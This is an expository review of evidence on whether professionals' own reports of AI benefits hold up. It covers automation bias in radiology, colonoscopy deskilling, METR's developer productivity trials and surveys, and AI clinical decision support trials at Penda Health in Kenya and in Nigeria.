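Random assignment also helps account for mistakes people would have made without the wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) gave breast-imaging residents wrong advice and counted responses that matched it as automation bias. Some residents would have made the same mistake unaided, so the count alone overstates the bias. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, mistakes that physicians would have made anyway should be about equally common in both groups,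 so they cancel out when the groups are compared.

*Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had directly tested whether fluent text makes automation bias worse. Many people suspect that it does, and the idea is plausible.

### When agreement is not confirmation

Suppose a doctor uses an AI system on 100 cases, each with two possible diagnoses, and follows every suggestion. A second doctor writes down her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. She is right in 80% of cases, and her mistakes are independent of the AI's.

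| System's accuracy | First doctor's correct diagnoses | Disagreements the first doctor sees | Disagreements the second doctor sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 0 | 23 |
| 80% | 80 | 0 | 32 |
| 60% | 60 | 0 | 44 |

The first doctor can truthfully say, "I've used it on 100 patients and never disagreed with it." She could say the same of any of the three systems, so her statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help tell them apart. The second doctor can't tell from a disagreement whether she or the system was wrong, but the number of disagreements gives her some information about the system, and each one is a case worth checking.

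Real users fall somewhere in between, and the results of Dratsch and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how strongly their agreement indicates that a suggestion is right. The inexperienced readers agreed with 79.7% of the right suggestions and misrated 80.2% of the images with wrong ones. If all of those wrong ratings matched the suggestion, their agreement had a likelihood ratio of 79.7 ÷ 80.2, or about 1. For the very experienced readers, the same calculation gives 82.3 ÷ 54.5, or about 1.5, which would raise a listener's belief in a suggestion from 50% to 60%. These ratios are minimum values, because some of the wrong ratings may have differed from the suggestion. Still, an inexperienced colleague's agreement may add almost no evidence to the machine's suggestion.

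Confidence can likewise come from the machine. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI system's output and gave reasons for any changes. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. This kind of confidence gives a hospital no independent evidence for the AI, because it comes from trusting the AI.

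### Losing the skill to compare

Someone who relies on a machine for long enough may also get worse at working without it. Suppose a doctor is right in 85% of cases and an AI system in 80%. After two years of relying on the system, her unaided accuracy falls to 75%. If she now says the system is better than she is, she is correct, but only because she has become worse. The system also improves her work more than it did before, because her unaided work is worse.

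The main evidence that using AI can make doctors worse at working without it comes from Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy, and used it on some days but not others. The study covers 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors, with 27.6 years of experience on average, did without the system. In the three months before it arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, on days when it was off, they did so in 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

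On days when the system was on, the rate was 25.3%. A doctor who compared the two kinds of day in early 2022 would have concluded that the AI added about three points. But the rate with AI was about three points below the previous autumn's rate, although that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the same effect may have inflated the benefit in earlier randomised trials, because doctors in the control groups may have been using AI on their other patients.

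The study was observational, so the AI may not have caused the drop. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, partly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more people off waiting lists. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, which would be expected if those rates had been high partly by luck. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, didn't change. However, adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result.

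In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues proposed a kinder interpretation. Doctors with a reliable detector may get less practice at spotting polyps and give more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. The letter's writers call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the machine fails. Even on that interpretation, doctors have become worse judges of the part of the job that the machine took over. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described their work as hypothesis-generating.

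Later studies have not found the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
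|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after AI than before it. Pedersen and colleagues note that they tested doctors after removing the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so a loss of skill might be real but temporary.

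That explanation fits less well with *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025). Doctors at one Japanese centre worked for three years in rooms with and without AI, and their detection rate without it did not decline. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East point out that doctors in this study found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and only 16 in an equally large group with it. They suspect that the system distracts doctors with trivial growths. Okumura and colleagues answer in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the numbers are small and that cancers averaging 20 mm across are hard to overlook, so the groups probably differed in ways nobody had measured.

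Together, the three studies make a lasting loss of skill in colonoscopy look doubtful, but a temporary loss is still possible. A professional who says that AI now outperforms her should still be asked how well she performed before she started using it.

### Where the help was real

The strongest evidence that AI support can improve results overall, despite automation bias, comes from Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read it and highlighted suspicious areas.

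Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women got a correct all-clear, so AI did not raise more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut reading workload by 44%, as AuntMinnieEurope reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* (2026). The headline is wrong about interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screening rounds. The researchers found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12% fewer with AI, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial shows that AI was not much worse on this measure and leaves open whether it was better.

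The radiologists in this trial may well have followed some wrong suggestions, as they did in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. If so, the AI helped them find more cancers than over-reliance made them miss, much as the flight simulator's aid raised the students' overall score. A Swedish radiologist who says that the system improved screening is probably right, but the trial tracked cancers that appeared long after she had read the scans, and she could not have known about most of those. The trial tested a way of organising screening in which radiologists still read the images, so it doesn't show that the AI is better than a radiologist.

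Warning people to be careful has not been enough to prevent over-reliance. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students fly the simulator alone or in pairs. Students who received a lesson on commission and omission errors followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for students with ordinary training. Ordering students to verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" or adding a second crew member. Nothing reduced omission errors, perhaps because people have nothing to verify when the machine gives no instruction. The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues took a far longer course, but the planted errors still affected them.

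A sense of responsibility may help. In the study by Mosier and colleagues, pilots who felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But the experimenters' attempts to make pilots accountable didn't significantly improve performance, so the careful pilots may have been the ones who already felt accountable.

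## Software developers who felt faster than they were

Unlike a radiologist reading a scan that AI has marked, a programmer can often check an AI system's work on the spot by running the code. But she can't check whether the system saved her time in the same way, because she does each task only once, with AI or without it. In 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a trial that compared how much time developers thought they had saved with how long they actually took.

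### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. METR recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

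Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers did 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, averaging two hours each, and METR paid them $150 an hour. Fixing the tasks in advance mattered because earlier studies had often counted lines of code or submitted changes, and AI can increase both without more work getting done.

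When the coin flip allowed AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. METR also asked economists and machine-learning experts to predict the result, and paid them more for better predictions.

| Estimate | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, in advance | −39% |
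| 54 machine-learning experts, in advance | −38% |
| Developers, in advance | −24% |
| Developers, afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured change runs from 2% to 39% more time. Even at the low end, the developers' later estimate was 22 percentage points too favourable.

At the measured rate, a task that takes an hour without AI takes 71 minutes with it. A developer who believes that AI cut her time by 20% must think the task would have taken 89 minutes without it, which is almost 50% longer than the actual hour.

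The raw averages differed by even more, 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the developers' own forecasts, by fitting the equation

log(time taken) = a + b × (1 if AI allowed, 0 if not) + c × log(forecast time without AI) + error

Here b measures the effect of AI on tasks the developers had expected to take equally long. A 19% increase corresponds to a b of about 0.17. The developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so its result couldn't influence the forecasts.

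The developers' forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.59 for tasks without AI and 0.64 for tasks with it, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer. They also reported their hours accurately. On the tasks with suitable screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on the recordings and 24% based on the developers' own figures. But they misjudged how working with AI compared with working without it, which is the comparison professionals make when they say AI helped them.

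### Where the time went

METR's researchers labelled what the developers were doing in 143 hours of screen recordings. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output, and they were idle somewhat more often. One developer said he went on Twitter while he waited.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was that the developers knew their code so well that AI had little to add, and they were slowed more on the kinds of task they knew best. Another was that the projects were large and complicated. A third was that the AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and 56% of them said they often had to make major changes to its code. A fourth was that the AI lacked unwritten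 knowledge, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay to keep older software working.

The fifth explanation is the developers' optimism. They were free to stop using AI whenever it slowed them down, which in principle should have kept the slowdown small, but they thought it was helping and kept using it. If this is right, their mistaken belief contributed to the slowdown. All five explanations are tentative, because Becker and colleagues had to split a small sample many ways to look for them.

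### Why the developers did not notice

The trial explains the slowdown better than it explains why developers misperceived it, but part of the reason is that each developer did too few tasks to measure the effect reliably. Even with 246 tasks, METR could only estimate that AI increased the time taken by somewhere between 2% and 39%. Developers did about 15 tasks each on average. With a sixteenth of the data and the same amount of noise, the interval would run from 36% less time to 121% more, so a developer who kept perfect records and analysed them correctly would usually have learned very little.

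Developers' guesses were on average 39 points too favourable, which looks like a shared bias. A lack of data would make their guesses scatter, but it doesn't explain why they leaned one way.

The developers may have felt faster because the work felt easier. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the study. But *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study that surveyed engineers using coding agents, found almost no correlation (0.11) between respondents' ratings of cognitive load and the hours they said they saved. If engineers judged speed by ease, those who found the work lighter should have reported saving many more hours. This counts against the explanation, but the survey compares different people using newer tools, so it can't rule it out for the 2025 trial.

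The developers' error seems more likely to have come from their expectations. The economists and machine-learning experts, who had not done any of the tasks, were further off than the developers. The developers' own estimate only fell from 24% to 20% after weeks of experience, so they may have mostly repeated what they and nearly everyone else believed at the start.

### Objections to the sample and the setting

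Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before the trial, a figure critics often cite. Those developers were slowed about as much as the others, and there was no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use. The paper originally reported that the one developer with more than 50 hours of experience was faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had over 100 hours. That developer was slower with AI, and including them lowers the estimated speedup for developers with more than 50 hours from 25% to about zero. Two developers are too few to show whether long practice helps.

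The developers knew they were in an experiment, and several said this sometimes led them to overuse AI. They may also have done more on each task when they could use AI. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour with it, but that difference could be due to chance, and longer code isn't necessarily better. Developers who said their tasks had grown were slowed less than the rest, which is the opposite of what one would expect if extra work explained the slowdown.

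The setting is a more serious limitation. Becker and colleagues write that their results are compatible with large speedups on new projects or unfamiliar code. In *Vibe Coding*, a review of research on AI-assisted programming, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) conjecture that AI saves time on new code but saves much less on mature code, or even slows developers down. That would explain much of the disagreement between studies, but the reviewers found no study designed to test it.

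Relying on a single trial is also a problem. The reanalysis *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* estimates the average effect across many similar trials, if their true effects varied as much as those in medicine and economics do. It puts the probability of an average slowdown at only 66% to 79%, depending on the assumptions.

These objections greatly weaken any general claim that AI slowed programmers down in early 2025. They weaken the finding about self-reports much less, because METR compared the same people's estimates and times on the same work. As a group, these 16 experienced professionals thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, whether or not it slowed other developers.

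### The follow-up that METR distrusts

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work through a whole task by themselves. Ten of the original developers came back, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects. Together they did more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
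|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero. METR still thinks AI probably sped these developers up, and by more than the figures suggest, because some developers and tasks are missing from the data.

More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would take equally long without AI, and AI saves her 5% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three. She saves 21.5% overall. If she holds back the three tasks on which AI helps most, even a perfectly run trial of the other seven will measure a saving of only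 5%.

The trial had other problems. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, so it was hard to tell how long a task had taken.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside blogger, TFD (2026), tried to estimate how much the missing tasks matter. TFD found a speedup of 6% in the whole sample, 12% on tasks where the developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. When TFD assumed that half of the data was missing and that AI helped about as much on the missing tasks as in the most favourable parts of the sample, the estimated speedup rose to about 20%.

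TFD calls this a rough heuristic and deliberately uses assumptions that favour high speedups, but it isn't an upper limit. One developer told METR that he avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. If he was right, AI saves 90% of the time on those tasks, and that saving is missing from the data on submitted tasks.

The gap between 12% and 5% suggests that developers had some idea of where AI would help, but they seem to have overestimated how much. An hour is 12% of a task that takes just over eight hours, so on shorter tasks the forecasts were too high on average. TFD gives no margin of error for these figures and uses the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference.

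### What a refusal is worth as evidence

When a developer turns down paid work because she would have to give up AI, her refusal is a kind of practitioner report, and it is good evidence that she sincerely values the tool. Unlike praise, the refusal costs her money, since the work pays $50 an hour for tasks she chooses herself.

It is weaker evidence that the tool makes her faster. Most of the developers in the first trial also kept using Cursor afterward, although AI had slowed them down on average. As Becker and colleagues point out, they presumably got something out of it, but it needn't have been speed. In the follow-up, developers gave METR mixed reasons. The one who avoided the 20-hour tasks was making a claim about time. Another was torn about taking part because "I really like using AI!" A third compared working the old way to walking across a city after getting used to taking an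 Uber, which could be about speed, habit or both.

People who get used to working with AI can come to see their unaided pace as slow. *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (Abou Khamis, Assal and Matrawy, 2026) reports on interviews with 14 system administrators and other IT professionals who used AI every day. One said he could not imagine working without it. Another felt bad about going back to manual research, which took a full day instead of 15 to 30 minutes. They had begun to judge their unaided work by the pace they reached with AI. They also described a lot of rewriting prompts and checking answers that nobody counted. Someone in that position might refuse to work without AI even if it saved little time once the checking was included. And if relying on AI has eroded her skills, as may have happened temporarily to the Polish endoscopists,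 she really is slower without it than she used to be.

The increase in refusals is more informative than the refusals themselves. During recruitment for the first trial, no developer told METR that losing AI on half their tasks would be a problem, although one said afterwards that they probably wouldn't do it again. By late 2025, this was a common complaint. Better tools would lead to more refusals, but so would several more months of getting used to AI and a two-thirds cut in pay. METR thinks the main cause was that developers expected more from AI. That is plausible, and they were probably right to expect more, but the refusals don't show how much more.

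They also make the question harder to answer, because the people who are surest that AI helps them won't supply the comparison that could show whether they are right.

### Speed uplift and value uplift

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity* (2026) gives separate results for how much they said AI increased the speed of their work and how much they said it increased the work's value.

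The two can differ a great deal without anyone making a mistake, because people take on different work when they have AI. Suppose an analyst has four analyses to do each week that take 40 hours without AI and 32 with it. She spends the other eight hours building four interactive dashboards that are nice to have but not very important.

| Work done in the week | Hours with AI | Hours it would take without AI | Value in points |
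|---|---|---|---|
| Four analyses | 32 | 40 | 40 |
| Four dashboards | 8 | 80 | 4 |

AI makes her 1.25 times as fast (40 ÷ 32) on the work she would have done anyway, and three times as fast (120 ÷ 40) on everything she did that week. Her work is only 1.1 times as valuable (44 ÷ 40). METR distinguishes these three measures in *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026), and "AI makes me three times as productive" could refer to any of them.

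In the survey, the median reported speedup from AI was 3x. METR asked about value in three ways, and the medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x. One question was how many months respondents would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI. Another was how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire instead. Two of the value questions should have produced nearly equivalent answers but didn't, which suggests many people found them hard to answer.

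Respondents also put their value uplift at 1.3 times for March 2025 and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. At the time of the first estimate's reference date, developers in METR's trial were slower with AI but felt faster. The survey respondents were different people with different jobs, so they may have been right, but they were estimating a year later what their work would have been worth without AI.

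METR's own staff reported less value uplift than any other group. They may have been more accurate because they knew about the first trial, an explanation METR weakly favors. They may also have overcorrected, or have jobs in which AI helps less. No one measured their work, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

METR then examined the seven people who had claimed a value uplift of at least 10 times on two or more questions. It could check public work that two of them had done with AI, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two more described things that the researchers doubted agents could do. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity, not in value. The last two had given too little detail to judge. METR confirmed none of the seven claims, although its researchers relied on their own impressions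 and knew what each person had claimed.

The survey's respondents were not a representative sample. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, many other respondents came through its staff's contacts, and METR paid about 70% of the participants. The median participant said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR treats that answer as weak evidence, since nobody had to pay and the employer gets much of the benefit.

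### Whether other people make the same mistake

In its survey report, METR says it knows of only one study, its own first trial, that compared people's estimates of their productivity gains with a field experiment on the same people, using the same measure. The 39-point gap therefore comes from 16 developers using early-2025 tools, and any wider claim has to rely on less direct evidence.

Some of the evidence comes from experiments on much smaller tasks. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered studies with 2,691 participants, using tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or naming five Olympic medallists. In the second, one group predicted how long the tasks would take, and another did them, either alone or with a chatbot.

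| | Predicted time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With a chatbot | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saving | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their unaided time quite well but expected the chatbot to be twice as fast as it was. They seem to have overlooked the work of using it, since writing the prompts alone took 49 seconds on average. On the easier tasks, the chatbot made people 10 seconds slower. The overestimate was mostly specific to AI, because participants expected help from another person to save far less time.

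The third study is the most relevant to professionals who have used AI for months. Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks with AI or alone, then let them choose whether to use it on later tasks. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone, and were more inclined to believe that it was faster. Experience made the error worse, at least in this experiment. But the experiment lasted only one session, and a programmer who delegates a day's work to an agent has far more to gain than someone who pastes in a sum.

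Research on professional programmers shows a similar pattern. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, a systematic review of studies of AI coding assistants, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, of which a typical study used about five. Results based on opinions or general tendencies were largely positive, while those based on objective measurements and statistical tests included many more neutral and negative findings. Some of that difference may arise because the studies measured different things in different settings, and because a small study can easily miss a real effect.

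Developers' answers also show that they can like a tool that saves them little time. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), a survey of 2,898 engineers, 86% were satisfied with the assistant GitHub Copilot, but about 60% reported saving less than an hour. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of the developers surveyed said that AI had increased their productivity. Editor logs also showed that AI users wrote more code than non-users, which is compatible with higher productivity but doesn't establish it.

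So people in general probably overestimate the time AI saves them. But the error probably varies so much with the tool and the task that it would be a mistake to subtract 39 points from somebody's estimate.

### Newer tools and newer measurements

The 2025 slowdown does not describe the AI tools of late 2026. The developers did most of their tasks in February and March 2025, using models that newer ones have long since replaced. In November 2026, METR's tests of public models still showed rapid improvement in abilities relevant to AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). A developer who now says that AI makes her faster is probably right, but she is still guessing how much faster, because she hasn't done the same work without it.

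*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses company records from 718 firms up to March 2026 to compare those that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later or not at all. Coding agents increased lines of code by 30% and code changes submitted for review by 23%. The number of finished tasks and projects did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and more of the submitted changes needed revision.

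Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found larger effects with a similar pattern. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), developers who used AI increased their coding activity by up to 180%, but started only 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases. A programmer who says she now writes code twice as fast may be correct, and her company may still ship only slightly more software, because she is reporting on her own part of the process and the delay has moved to the colleagues who review her code.

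Neither of these studies assigned AI at random. The newest randomised measurement is a pilot from the end of November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Every participant had eight hours to make the same piece of model-training code run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Participants had no reason to refuse to take part, since they all got an AI model, and they couldn't hold back the tasks on which AI helps most, since the task was fixed. But a comparison between two models can't show how much faster researchers work with either model than without AI.

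## Clinicians who said an AI assistant improved care

METR could check its developers' impressions of speed by timing their work. Clinicians who praise an AI assistant often say that it improved care, which is harder to check because "care" can mean how the work feels to the clinician, how another doctor rates the clinician's decisions, or whether the patient recovers. An assistant can improve one of these without changing the others. Researchers have studied all three for a single tool in Kenya, and the results differ.

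### How AI Consult interrupts a visit

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes AI Consult, software that checks an officer's notes during the visit. When she moves on from a key field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends her notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A green tick means there are no concerns. A yellow bell means there is advice, which she can open or ignore. A red alert pops up, and she must acknowledge it before continuing, though she doesn't have to follow it.

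Penda first checked the notes only when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back.

In early 2025, Penda gave a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool. The study compared 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it, over almost 40,000 visits. In the first month, Penda trained the users and fixed faults. From March, it also coached them and showed each one how often she left red alerts unresolved compared with her colleagues.

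A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then used the written records to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits. They did not know which clinicians had the tool or that the study was about AI. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, where 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error. Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits to ask whether they felt better.

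| Measure | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians who said the tool improved their care | not applicable | 36 of 36 who answered |
| Visits with a diagnostic error | about 35% | about 29% |
| Visits with a treatment error | about 57% | about 49% |
| Patients not feeling better after eight days | 4.3% | 3.8% |

The error rates follow from the published reductions of 16% in diagnostic errors, or one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% in treatment errors, or one fewer in every 14. Both reductions are too large to put down to chance, but the difference in recovery could be due to chance.

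The clinicians' answers are the most favourable of the three measures and the least informative. Only 63% of those with the tool replied, and their employer had spent weeks encouraging them to use it. Clinicians could also rate each piece of advice with a thumbs up or down, and about 87% of the ratings in the first two weeks were positive. But they often left the red alerts unresolved, so in the first month the tool reduced treatment errors by only 4%, which could be chance. They may have been right that the advice was good, but it wasn't yet changing much of what they did.

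OpenAI funded the study and helped with the analysis, and several authors worked for Penda. Random assignment and blinding limit how much these ties could have affected the error rates.

### Better notes and better decisions

The physicians on the panel never met the patients, so they could judge only what the clinicians had written down. AI Consult prompts clinicians for missing details, and by the end of the study its users' notes were about 600 characters long, compared with 490 for the other group. If a clinician listens to a child's chest and doesn't record it, the panel may count an error that never happened. Errors fell most in history-taking, by 32%, as one would expect if part of the gain came from fuller notes. Fuller notes probably don't explain all of it, because the panel also found fewer inappropriate medications.

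Korom and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate the same kind of records. Its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians who use a language model's feedback may learn to write notes that language models rate highly.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people who only read a patient's notes reach the same verdict as doctors who have seen the patient. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers examined patients and drafted care plans, then revised the plans after feedback from a language model. A physician independently examined and treated each patient, and later compared the health worker's two plans without being told which was which.

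The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and in 95% of encounters they said the AI had helped them provide better care. The physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans. The share was only about one percentage point lower for the revised plans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The revised plans were slightly less likely to lack a necessary medicine, but they included more useless tests.

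Academic physicians who had only the written records were more impressed. They reviewed 59 patients whose original plans had looked especially harmful or whose plans had changed a lot in quality.

| Who rated the plans for these 59 patients | Original plans with an error | Change after AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians, from the records | 63% | −16 points |
| Physicians who had examined the patients | 93% | −4 points, could be chance |

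The academics may have been the better judges. Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, and the academics, who were more highly trained, may have understood the long-term risks better. Or the doctors on site may have known which patients wouldn't keep up an aggressive treatment. With only 59 patients, some of the gap may also be due to chance. But laboratory tests didn't support the academics' enthusiasm either. After the AI's feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more negative tests for anaemia and urinary infections. They didn't detect more cases of any of the three.

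The Nigerian figures also give a rough estimate of how strongly a health worker's report of better care indicates that the AI reduced harm. The on-site physicians judged the two plans equally harmful for 51% of patients, so the AI can have reduced harm for at most 49%. Since health workers reported better care in 95% of encounters, they must have done so in at least 46 of every 51 where the harm was equal, or 90%. Even if they also reported better care every time the AI reduced harm, such a report would be only about 1.1 times as likely when it reduced harm as when it made no difference (a likelihood ratio of 100 ÷ 90). This estimate assumes the physicians were right and ignores benefits other than reduced harm.

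### Why recovery barely changed

The Kenyan panel found a treatment error in about half of all visits, yet about 96% of the patients Penda reached felt better within eight days. Most people who visit a primary care clinic with a cough or a fever recover whatever the clinician prescribes, so a patient given a needless antibiotic usually gets well despite the error.

Suppose, generously, that every patient who still felt unwell had been harmed by a treatment error, and that AI Consult prevented those errors as often as it prevented others. A 13% reduction would lower the share of patients who still felt unwell from 4.3% to about 3.7%. The study found 3.8%. So the small difference in recovery is consistent with the tool helping as much as the ratings suggest, but also with it not helping at all.

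Telling these apart takes a lot of patients. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, a simple trial needs roughly

patients per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates of bad outcomes in the two groups. Distinguishing 4.3% from 3.8% takes about 24,000 patients per group, and Penda had reached fewer than 8,000 in each. The number rises quickly as the difference shrinks, because the formula divides by its square.

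Patients' answers also depend on more than their health. Among patients who received an inappropriate medicine, 7.9% later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones, apparently because some patients wanted the antibiotic.

### The trial of patient outcomes

A second trial made patients' health the main outcome. NIHR Birmingham BRC announced it in June in *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants phoned the patients after three and 14 days. Six Kenyan family physicians, who didn't know which officers had the tool, decided which cases counted as treatment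 failures, such as when a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency care or suffered harm from a missed diagnosis.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose care involved AI and 2.0% of those whose care didn't. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore didn't show that the tool helps patients recover, though a modest benefit is still possible.

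It may seem odd that adjustment can turn a slightly worse result into a better one. It can happen when the two groups have different shares of their patients at the riskier clinics, as in this invented example:

| | Without AI: failures | With AI: failures |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 8 of 800 (1.0%) | 4 of 500 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 10 of 200 (5.0%) | 20 of 500 (4.0%) |
| Both clinics | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 24 of 1,000 (2.4%) |

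AI is better at both clinics but looks worse overall, because more of its patients attended Clinic B. Patients in the real trial were also unevenly split. One clinic contributed 585 patients without AI and 90 with it, while another contributed 401 without and 1,088 with. The adjusted figure is therefore fairer, but a news story that gives only that figure can mislead. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but does not mention that the group with AI had more failures before adjustment.

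The physicians also reviewed 2,000 records and, as in the other Penda study, the ones written with AI got better ratings. The odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. Neither study shows a clear effect on health.

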